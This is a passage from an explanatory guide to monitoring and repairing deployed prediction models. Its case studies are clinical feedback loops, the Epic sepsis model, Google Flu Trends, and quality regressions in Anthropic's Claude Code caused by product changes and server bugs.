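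*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines the choice of alarm. It considers a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. A doctor who sees the prediction either books a follow-up appointment within five days or discharges the patient without one.

Hospitals often judge a readmission model by its predictive values. The positive predictive value is the share of patients predicted to return who do return, and the negative predictive value is the share of patients predicted not to return who don't. If doctors book appointments for high-risk patients and the appointments prevent returns, the positive predictive value looks too low and the negative predictive value tends to look too high.

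The paper compares three things a hospital could monitor instead. For each, the hospital could use ordinary records or randomise which patients get an appointment.

| Alarm sounds when | With ordinary records | With randomised appointments |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values, corrected for treatment, are too low | Needs an initial study of who gets appointments, a real chance of either option for every kind of patient, and no hidden reasons for treatment | Needs only a real chance of either option, which the hospital can guarantee |
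| Corrected values are too low in any named group | Same, plus enough data to set a limit for each group | Same, plus a limit for each group |
| Predictions are too extreme in any group | Needs no hidden reasons for treatment | Needs no such assumption |

The correction for the first two options works like the one for biopsies. If a patient who went without an appointment had a one in ten chance of doing so, the team counts that patient ten times. If the chance was one in a thousand, a single patient counts a thousand times and can greatly change the estimate. This problem gets worse as the model becomes more accurate, because doctors are then likely to follow it more often.

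In 12 simulated settings, the researchers made the model less accurate after the 500th patient and recorded how soon each alarm sounded. An alarm that ignored the effect of appointments was the fastest when risk changed for all patients, though partly because the positive predictive value had already dropped when doctors began using the model. In other settings it was among the slowest. Of the alarms that accounted for appointments, the one for extreme predictions was consistently the most likely to detect the decline.

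Randomising sped up detection when the change affected patients who had appointments, because it gave more patients an appointment than doctors would have, but it slowed detection when the change affected patients without appointments, because it left fewer of them to observe. The researchers conclude that monitoring for extreme predictions with ordinary records is a reasonable choice here. It is also the easiest option to put into practice, but its alarms are harder to interpret, because they may mean the model was badly calibrated for some small group from the start.

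### Comparing the remedies

A holdout group is the clearest way to detect this feedback. The team randomly chooses some patients whose doctors will not see the model's prediction, and uses their records to check and retrain the model. Doctors can still give these patients any treatment they think is needed. Suppose the team in the stroke example holds out 100 of the 1,000 patients, and their doctors would treat none of them without the score. About 40 of the 100 will have a stroke, compared with 180 of the other 900, or 20%. This shows that the model's prediction of a 40% risk without treatment is still right, and that using the model halves the risk. With only 100 patients in the holdout group, though, the 40% estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points.

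The size of the group is a compromise. Let N be the number of patients, n the number held out, a the harm to each held-out patient, and b/n the harm to each of the others from the errors of a model trained on n records. Then

total harm = a × n + (b/n) × (N − n).

If N is 100,000, a is 1 and b is 100, total harm is lowest, at roughly 6,200, when n is about 3,200. Holding out only 500 patients would raise it to 20,400 because the model would be poor, and holding out 20,000 would raise it to the same level because too many people would go without the model. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues provide methods for estimating the best size from real data.

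Randomising only near the decision threshold is less likely to harm patients. The hospital might randomise treatment for patients with a predicted risk between 28% and 32%, where doctors have least reason to prefer one option. The odds need not be equal, so most patients can still get the recommended treatment. But the results cover only this narrow range, so the team would not find out from them if the model became badly wrong about patients with a 70% risk.

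Logging records whether and when staff saw the prediction, what they did next and, if they overrode it, why. Logging is cheap compared with a trial, and most other remedies depend on it. But Chislett and colleagues point out that many UK health services lack the systems to record such interventions, and that even a complete log cannot show how much a score influenced a surgeon who was already inclined to operate.

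Causal adjustment uses such records to estimate what would have happened without the model. It doesn't require withholding anything from anyone, but it assumes that doctors had no unrecorded reasons for their decisions. The team must also define what it wants to estimate. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) notes that the original theory of performative prediction only compares models that are in use. It doesn't include the case where no model is used, so it can't define the effect of introducing one. Another approach is to predict each patient's outcome both with and without treatment, which would have shown that radiotherapy helped patients with fast-growing tumours most.

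Excluding records that the model influenced is the weakest remedy on its own. If the team drops all treated patients in the stroke example, it has no recent data on anyone with a predicted risk above 30%. If doctors left a few untreated, those few were probably healthier than their scores suggested. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore insist that a team create a holdout group deliberately, rather than use patients who received a score and happened to go untreated. Still, every record should carry a label showing whether a model influenced it, so that a later team can tell which data are safe to use.

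### Is it ethical to withhold a useful prediction?

The objection to a holdout group is that, if a prediction helps doctors, the patients held out will receive worse care so that others can have a better model. In the stroke example, holding out 100 patients causes about 20 extra strokes.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that refusing to use a holdout group can be the less ethical choice, because an inaccurate model harms everyone who relies on it. In the stroke example, retraining without one caused 200 extra strokes. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the total harm when using holdout groups grows in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. With eight times as many patients, the total harm is four times as large, whereas with a constant error per patient it would be eight times as large.

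That reply depends on the model needing an update. Keeping version 1 would have caused no extra strokes while the untreated risk stayed at 40%. The proof assumes that risks drift substantially and that more accurate predictions lead to better outcomes. If a team has no evidence of drift, a permanent holdout group is hard to justify, but a small or occasional one may be enough to check for drift.

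The argument is also based on total harm across a population, while a doctor has a duty to the individual patient. Chislett and colleagues accept that random holdout groups may breach that duty. They note that patients keep access to every treatment, but patients can hardly ask for a treatment that nobody knows they need. They also say that for some outcomes the danger may be too great even if the patient consents.

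In the UK, doctors do not need a patient's consent to use a prediction model, but Chislett and colleagues think doctors may need consent to withhold one. Volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so a model retrained on their records could be less accurate for groups that seldom volunteer. Withholding the model from whole hospitals, chosen at random, lets each doctor treat all their patients alike, but it makes the quality of care depend on where people live.

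The objection is weakest when nobody knows whether the model helps. Withholding it from a random group is then an ordinary clinical trial, and the radiotherapy example shows that patients without the model may do better. The objection is strongest when trials have already shown a benefit, as they have for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and helps doctors decide who should take aspirin. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use this score as their main example. Women in the holdout group would get the best care available without the score, but they would face a higher risk of pre-eclampsia.

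## Find the cause and choose a repair

Once someone has confirmed an alarm, the team should find the cause before changing the model. If a new thermometer has started sending readings in Celsius, retraining fits the model to the wrong units, and the errors return when somebody fixes the thermometer.

### An order of diagnosis

Six questions cover most causes. The easiest checks come first, partly because a simple fault can look like a more serious one. For example, a broken input can look like a change in the patients, and a new definition of the outcome like a change in the disease.

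| Question | Check | Usual repair if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the data broken? | Look for missing values and changed units; rerun stored test records | Fix the source and leave the model alone |
| Has the yardstick moved? | Score the same predictions under the old and new definitions of the outcome | Correct the outcome data, or redefine the target |
| Have the cases changed? | Compare error rates within groups of similar cases | Recalibrate, or refit if the training data held few such cases |
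| Has the relation changed? | See whether errors have risen within those groups too | Refit on recent outcomes |
| Has the model influenced its data? | Compare cases where staff did and did not see the prediction | Create a holdout group before retraining |
| Was it never good? | Score the model on the period before the trouble, against a simple baseline | Redesign or retire |

Changed cases and a changed relation are hard to tell apart, because both can raise the average error. If the team divides the cases into groups, it can split the rise into two parts:

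change in error = Σ (new share − old share) × old error + Σ new share × (new error − old error).

The first sum measures the effect of the new mix of cases, and the second measures the effect of changed error rates within the groups. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are surgical, with a 4% error rate, and half are medical, with a 12% rate, so the overall rate is 8%. A year later, only 20% are surgical, the error rates are 5% for surgical patients and 15% for medical patients, and the overall rate is 13%. The new mix accounts for 2.4 of the 5 extra points, and higher error rates within the groups account for 2.6. The split doesn't detect changes in the patients within a group, so if the medical patients have become sicker, part of the 2.6 points also comes from a change in cases.

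### The sepsis alerts of spring 2020

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly, so early treatment matters. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical records software, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each hospital patient a risk score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. At the University of Michigan, a score of 6 or more triggered an alert.

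In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses had complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, counting at most one per patient per day.

| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
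|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert more than doubled, partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and those patients are usually healthier than the rest. If the remaining 6,634 patients had produced the same 953 alerts as before, the share would have been 14%. The smaller number of patients therefore accounts for about 5 of the 11 extra percentage points, and 410 additional alerts account for the other 6.

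This split assumes that none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert. If they would have triggered alerts at the average rate, the remaining patients would account for only about 622 alerts, leaving 741 additional ones to explain. The weekly figures are more consistent with the first assumption. In the week after the first case, the hospitals had 1,237 fewer patients but only 10 fewer alerts a day. Most of the beds had emptied by the second week, but most of the additional alerts came in the third.

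Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we can't tell from their count whether the additional alerts were wrong. Many of the alerts may have been correct, because COVID-19 patients were often severely ill. Even correct alerts can burden busy nurses, and hospitals had designed their sepsis response mainly for bacterial infections.

### Applying the six questions

The counts alone cannot rule out broken data. A faulty connection at one hospital would not have raised alerts in most of the larger hospitals, but a fault in Epic's software could have. Rerunning stored patient records through the model would have shown in a day whether the data was broken.

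A change in how outcomes were measured could not have caused the rise, because counting alerts involves no outcome data. The cases had clearly changed, but it is less certain that the relation between the inputs and sepsis had changed too. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research which found that the model ranked patients with and without COVID-19 about equally well, even though those with COVID-19 triggered many more alerts. That suggests they triggered more alerts because they were sicker. But accuracy could still have fallen overall. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses, and many hospitals became more like that in spring 2020.

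A change in hospital policy can alter the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome, even if no new disease appears. Doctors order a blood test for lactate when they suspect sepsis, so a model can learn to treat the order itself as a warning sign. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* points out that such a model would get worse if a hospital began ordering the test more often.

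Feedback is also possible because common definitions of sepsis depend on what doctors do. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, patients count as having a suspected infection if doctors take a culture and give antibiotics. An alert can prompt doctors to do both, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition and the alert more likely to be counted as correct.

The answer to the last question turned out to matter most, and the evidence for it predates the pandemic.

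### A model that was weak from the start

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), also called the c-statistic, on which random guessing scores 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The model triggered alerts in 18% of stays but still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only about one in eight alerted patients had it.

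The gap came partly from different definitions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and set its onset at the time a doctor intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's definition had little clinical meaning, though its analysis was not wrong.

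Epic replied that the researchers had chosen too low a threshold and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases. The threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which measures ranking across all thresholds. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. That is a benefit if staff act on the alerts, but it amounts to only one such patient for every 38 stays with an alert.

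The Michigan case was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies, one covering nine hospitals, and found an average AUC of 0.65.

Kamran and colleagues then examined 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020 to find out when the model made its correct predictions. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria.

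| Predictions counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before doctors ordered any relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

Before doctors acted, the model did no better than chance. The researchers suspect that it relied on inputs, such as antibiotics, that reflected the doctors' own suspicions. Doctors learn little from a warning based on those inputs.

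Part of the drop occurs because less information is available earlier in a stay. To allow for this, the researchers built a basic model from vital signs, nurses' scores, personal characteristics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If that 0.09 drop measures how much harder early prediction is, the remaining 0.06 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop may be due to its reliance on doctors' actions. Even at its best stage before the onset of sepsis, Epic's model was barely better than the basic one.

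Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in different clinical settings and found that patients had 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis and received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. This does not contradict the Michigan results, because an alert may speed up treatment even when a doctor already suspects sepsis. A hospital where a pharmacist or nurse responds to every alert may also benefit more than one where busy staff ignore them. Since the benefit depends on both the alert and the response, a hospital cannot assume that installing the model will bring the same benefit.

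Together, the studies point to two separate problems. The change in patients probably caused the surge of alerts in spring 2020, and pausing them was a sensible response. But the model's accuracy was already weak before then, so restoring it to its 2019 condition would only have returned its AUC to 0.63. A hospital that buys a model without testing it on its own patients should therefore start with the last question.

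### The redesigned sepsis model

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021 and released it in 2022. It replaced the formula with a different type of model, which each hospital trains on its own records, and adopted the Sepsis-3 definition. Epic said that Sepsis-3 had not existed when it developed its first model, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review.

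*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The old version kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the doctors' first relevant order.

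False alarms remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. That threshold ranged from 14 in one health system to 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few. The results exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available.

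Some of the improvement could come from the choice of sepsis definition, since Epic built the new version to predict Sepsis-3 and the researchers used Sepsis-3 to score it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored the new version's predictions for the same patients under three definitions. The AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for the definition used in federal quality reporting and 0.85 for the one CDC uses for surveillance. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. The new version therefore works under definitions it wasn't trained to predict, but a hospital that changed its definition could see the AUC change by 0.09 with the same model.

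By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 were still using the original.

### Comparing the repairs

The times in this table are rough and assume that the team has prepared in advance.

| Repair | Data needed | Time | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | None | Minutes | Patients lose any benefit, and staff may have come to rely on the model |
| Roll back to an earlier version | None, if the team kept a working copy | Minutes or hours | The old version may suit present conditions even less |
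| Recalibrate | About 100 recent events | Days | The ranking stays as poor as it was |
| Refit the same design | Hundreds or thousands of recent outcomes | Weeks | The model learns a temporary anomaly |
| Redesign | New inputs or outcomes, and a full validation | Months or years | The new model brings faults of its own |
| Retire | Evidence that a simpler method does as well | Days or months | Useful information disappears with the model |

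The harm from a pause depends on how much the model was helping. In the Michigan validation, the 183 patients whom doctors might have missed were spread over about ten and a half months, or four a week. At that rate, pausing the alerts for a month would lose about 17 chances to catch sepsis earlier and spare nurses several hundred false alarms.

Rolling back to an earlier version makes sense when the problem began with a new release, but it does not help when the world has changed, because the earlier version was usually trained on even older data.

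Recalibration corrects the predicted probabilities without changing the order in which the model ranks patients. A common method fits two numbers, a and b, to recent outcomes:

logit(new prediction) = a + b × logit(old prediction).

If only the overall level is wrong, the team can leave b at 1, so that the correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same amount. EuroSCORE, the heart surgery score that had come to predict 7.6% mortality when the true figure was 2.8%, would need its odds multiplied by about 0.35. That would lower a predicted risk of 20% (odds of 0.25) to about 8%. The correction has a margin of error of about 20% if it is based on 100 recent deaths, and about 40% if it is based on 25. Recalibration could not have fixed the original sepsis model, because its main fault was how it ranked patients.

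Refitting re-estimates all of the model's parameters, so it can correct the ranking, but it needs more data. If the model has influenced that data, refitting can also undo a successful model, as in the stroke example.

Lamaakal and colleagues designed a controller that automates part of this choice. It estimates whether the inputs, the relation between inputs and outcomes, or one subgroup has changed, then selects a repair accordingly. It must wait after each rollback or retraining. It does not check for broken data, feedback, or changes in how outcomes are measured, so a person still has to rule these out.

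### What happened when people repaired flu tracking

Google's 2013 revision of Flu Trends is a rare example of a publicly documented repair. In Kandula and Shaman's figures, the typical regional error was 0.54 percentage points in 2013–14, down from 2.4 the winter before but close to the 0.6 of 2011–12, when the model was already biased. CDC's own first-release figures were off by only 0.29 points. The revision may not account for the whole drop, since the old model might also have done better in 2013–14. Comparing the old and new models on the same weeks would have separated the effect of the repair from that of the season.

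Doornik's correction, a simpler repair, was available from 2010. It adds the change in Google's estimate to CDC's latest figure, which limits how long a failure lasts. If Google's estimate suddenly becomes 3 points too high and stays there, the corrected estimate is also 3 points too high for two weeks. After that, both Google figures in the calculation contain the same error, so it cancels. When the cause disappears, the corrected estimate is 3 points too low for two weeks and then recovers.

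The correction, using two-week-old CDC data, reduced the original model's average percentage error for 2008–09 from 30% to 14%. It did not help when Google's estimate was already at about the right level. In July and August 2009, it raised the updated model's error from 11% to 13%, because subtracting an earlier estimate adds that estimate's random error.

The correction also works poorly while an error is still growing. For the week of 13 January 2013, Google's estimate was 10.56% and the true figure was 4.52%. A correction based on CDC's figure from three weeks earlier would have given 6.07 + (10.56 − 7.90) = 8.73%. This removes less than a third of the error, because most of it appeared during those three weeks.

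Yang and colleagues went further and refitted their model, ARGO, every week on the previous two years of data. ARGO uses CDC's past figures and up to 100 individual search terms. The fitting method includes a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero, and on average the model kept 14 search terms. If a term stops following flu, its weight shrinks. Google's early models could not adjust terms individually because they added all the searches together before fitting.

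The table compares three models that the researchers refitted this way every week. Each value is a model's mean absolute error divided by the error from repeating CDC's previous figure, so a value below 1 means the model was more accurate than that baseline.

| Period | Recent CDC figures only | Recent CDC figures and Google's estimate | ARGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–December 2009 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
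| 2010–11 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 2011–12 | 0.95 | 1.31 | 0.75 |
| 2012–13 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.65 |
| 2013–14 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.39 |
| 2014–15 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.53 |

ARGO beat the baseline in every period, but it was still wrong at first when conditions changed suddenly. It underestimated flu in the week ending 2 May 2009, when swine flu visits jumped, and corrected itself a week later. In 2012–13 it missed the peak by one week, while Google missed it by about four.

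The middle column shows that a partial repair can still perform poorly. Adding official data to Google's estimate prevented a very large error in 2012–13, when Google's own error was five times the baseline's, but in three of the six periods the combined estimate was worse than repeating last week's figure.

Kandula and Shaman had more success with a similar approach. They used the previous three weeks of Google and CDC figures to correct Google's estimate with a more flexible model. This reduced the mean squared error by 44% in ordinary seasons and by 80% in 2012–13. Squaring exaggerates the improvement, so the typical error fell by less, about 25% and 55%. In 2012–13 that would still have left an error of about 1.1 points.

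All of these results except Google's own come from tests on past data, and the researchers who built the later models knew how Google's had failed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that another abrupt change to the search engine would make ARGO less accurate, though they expect it to recover quickly.

### Was Google's system worth keeping?

*Bring back Google Flu Trends* argues that Google gave up on a young system whose faults others later learned to correct. The essay points out that the official figures also contain errors and arrive late, and that search data was meant only to supplement them. It recommends adjusting the system continually and using several data sources, so that the others can compensate when one fails.

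The strongest evidence for this view comes from forecasting. Kandula and Shaman predicted flu one to four weeks ahead, with and without the corrected Google estimate. Including it reduced the error in every season and in all but two regions, however many weeks ahead they predicted. *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* describes a team that had used Google's estimates in a real forecasting competition to fill in the most recent weeks, before CDC's figures were available or final.

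Only Google could repair the model, because it never published the search terms. Lazer and colleagues found that without them, it was difficult or impossible for outsiders to reproduce the estimates or trace their errors. According to the essay, COVID-19 also changed how people search for infectious diseases, which makes any such system harder to build now.

The evidence supports keeping the search data and retiring the estimate that Google calculated from searches alone. Google did nearly this in 2015, when it closed the public site and gave its data to research groups. The public lost a free daily estimate, but by then anyone could have made a better one by combining the search data with CDC's reports.

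### How to check a repair

The safest first test is shadow running, in which the repaired model makes predictions on live cases but nobody sees or acts on them. Dutta and colleagues tested Epic's new version this way for more than five months at nine hospitals before deciding whether to use it. They calculated its AUC each week and found no decline. Because doctors never saw the scores, they could not have used them to decide who received cultures and antibiotics.

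The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' 2026 study instead switched to the new version and ran the old one silently, because they could not do without sepsis alerts during a test. The comparison is still useful, but the new version's alerts may have prompted some of the orders that define sepsis, which would inflate its measured accuracy. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

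Running both models on the same cases also saves expert time. Suppose two models make yes-or-no predictions for 1,000 patients and disagree on 90. Exactly one model is right in each of those 90 cases, so experts need to review only those to find out which model is more accurate. If the new model is right in 60 and the old one in 30, the difference is unlikely to be luck. Two equally accurate models would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 500 comparisons.

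Shadow running cannot show how people will respond to a model, so the next step is a staged release. A hospital might start with two randomly chosen wards and add more every few weeks if the results are good. If the model sends too many alerts, nurses on the first wards can report the problem before it affects the whole hospital.

The team should also decide before the release what will make it return to the old version. The rule should include something the team can measure immediately, as well as errors it can measure only later. For a sepsis model, the team might switch back if the share of patients with an alert exceeds 1.5 times its usual level for a week. In spring 2020, the 24 hospitals together passed that level two weeks after the first COVID-19 case, at least a week before Michigan paused its alerts. The old version also has to keep running in the background so that the team knows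 whether it still works when they need it.

### Retraining on a temporary anomaly

A repair can pass all of these checks and still fail later if the team fitted it to unusual data. Suppose heavy news coverage doubles flu searches for one winter, and a team then refits a search model to the last two winters. On a logarithmic scale, the best compromise overestimates flu by 41% in the winter with heavy coverage and underestimates it by 29% in the normal one. If the next winter is normal, the repaired model will be 29% too low, whereas the old model would have been right. Fitting to ten winters would reduce that error to 7%, but the model would then adapt much more slowly if the change were permanent.

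Something like this may have happened to the model that combined CDC figures with Google's estimate. In 2013–14 its error was 1.03 times the baseline's, while the error of Google's revised estimate alone was 0.89 times the baseline's. The combined model's weight on Google's estimate was based partly on data from the previous winter, when that estimate was badly wrong, and Google had since replaced the model that produced it. ARGO used the same two-year window but had its best season relative to the baseline, perhaps because it could reduce the weight of individual search terms.

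Retraining a sepsis model in April 2020 would have carried the same risk, because hospitals then had many COVID-19 patients and few planned operations, and the operations later resumed. When a team can't tell whether a change will last, it should start with an easily reversed repair, such as pausing the model or changing its threshold, and set a date to review it. If it does retrain, it should test the new model on data from the last normal period as well as on recent cases, and keep the old version ready in case conditions return to normal.

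## Monitor general-purpose language models in service

Most answers from a general-purpose language model, unlike flu estimates, are never officially checked. If a user asks the model to repair a program, the repair may work today but cause a fault months later, and the company that runs the model will probably never hear about it. The same request can also get a good answer one minute and a bad one the next.

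The product around the model can change too. A chat or coding product adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the user doesn't see. It also controls how much of the earlier conversation is included, how long the model reasons before it answers, and which servers handle the request. The answer the user receives depends on all of these as well as the model, so a team that monitors only the model will miss faults in the rest of the product.

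### Three product changes in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, complained that its work had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes, none of which altered a model.

| Change | In effect | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Less capable answers |
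| Old reasoning cleared when a user resumed an idle session | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper resumption | A bug kept clearing it, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to write briefly | 16 to 20 April | Less text | Worse code |

Reasoning effort controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic found in tests that medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. The company judged the loss worth accepting and made medium effort the default, but users disagreed. Although Anthropic added notices explaining how to change the setting, most people kept the default, and the company eventually reversed its decision.

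The second change had a bug. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation history so that it can check why it edited a file. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but the program also cleared it at every later turn. Claude therefore kept working with little record of its reasons.

This bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so tests that used only uninterrupted sessions could not have triggered it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the product displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week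 to find and confirm the cause.

The bug also had an effect that could be detected without judging output quality. Clearing the history stopped requests from reusing text the servers had already processed, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. Counting how often resumed sessions failed to reuse stored text might have pointed to the fault within days.

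The third change was an instruction for Claude to write at most 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction. A drop in one test among many could be chance, but that is less likely when two models show the same drop.

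The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. According to the software news site InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo published an independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as opening or editing a file. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files first. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms closely match the three causes. Monitors can count actions without judging whether each answer was right, though the counts can also change when users bring different work.

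Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, to run broad tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to add waiting periods and gradual releases for any change that might make the product less capable. The broader tests directly address the problem with the brevity instruction. Gradual release matters more for the effort setting, because the company already had the test results and learned only from users' reactions that it had weighed them wrongly.

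The API, which other companies pay to use, was unaffected throughout, so customers' own tests for a changed model would have found nothing.

### Three server faults in summer 2025

An earlier episode involved the servers. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its public status page, reports that a bug degraded responses to a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, and that the impact increased from 29 August. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, a retelling of the company's technical account, gives the details.

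The first bug sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer documents, at first affecting about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. After engineers made a routine change on 29 August to how they spread work between servers, the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected never exceeded 0.18%. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Some users therefore got many poor answers in a row while others saw nothing unusual.

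The second bug, a faulty server setting introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and syntax errors into code. The third, in a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a chip), sometimes removed the most probable next token from the model's choices. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for what seemed to be a smaller problem. They removed the workaround in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed the compiler bug it had been hiding. The same prompt could then succeed on one request and fail on the next.

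Anthropic explained that its tests missed all this because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A model that writes one faulty line of code may notice and correct it, so it still passes the test, but the user has waited longer and read worse work. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read users' conversations, particularly those that nobody had reported. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect them with that day's change to the servers.

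Anthropic responded with more sensitive tests, which it said it would run continuously on the live system, and with a check for unexpected characters. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a critic, Mike Hearn, who thought the company relied on broad evaluations where it needed unit tests, which check one small piece of code against a known answer. Unit tests are better for catching a compiler bug that drops the most likely token, but they are not enough on their own, because the history bug of 2026 passed them. The promised live testing did not prevent the later episode either, and Anthropic's evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems at first.

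### Why an average score hides small faults

Suppose a model completes 70% of a set of test tasks, and a team wants to notice if that falls to 67%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If it gives different tasks to the old and new versions, the number needed for each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

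where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Here that gives

n = 7.84 × (0.2211 + 0.2100) / 0.0009 ≈ 3,750.

The team therefore needs about 7,500 tasks in all. With a few hundred, it would usually miss the drop. Anthropic did not publish the size of the test that revealed the brevity problem, or whether "3%" meant three percentage points. If it meant 3% of a 70% success rate, or 2.1 points, the team would need about 7,600 tasks per version, or 15,200 in all.

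A fault that affects few requests is far harder to find this way. Suppose it halves the success rate on the requests it affects, from 70% to 35%:

| Share of requests affected | Overall success rate | Tasks needed for each version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 69.7% | 420,000 |
| 16% | 64.4% | 1,100 |
| 100% | 35.0% | 28 |

The last row also applies to a team that sends its test tasks straight to the faulty servers. Testing each route separately lets the team make, in minutes, a measurement that would otherwise be impossible.

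Looking for a specific symptom takes even less work. For example, an engineer who finds one English answer containing Chinese characters knows that something is wrong. If 0.8% of English answers contain them, a random sample of 373 English answers has a 95% chance of including at least one, because 0.992³⁷³ is about 0.05.

Teams can also reduce the number of tasks they need by running both versions on identical tasks and analysing the difference task by task, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. This removes the variation that comes from some tasks being hard for every version. If the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 1,900 tasks are enough to detect the drop from 70% to 67%, half as many as before.

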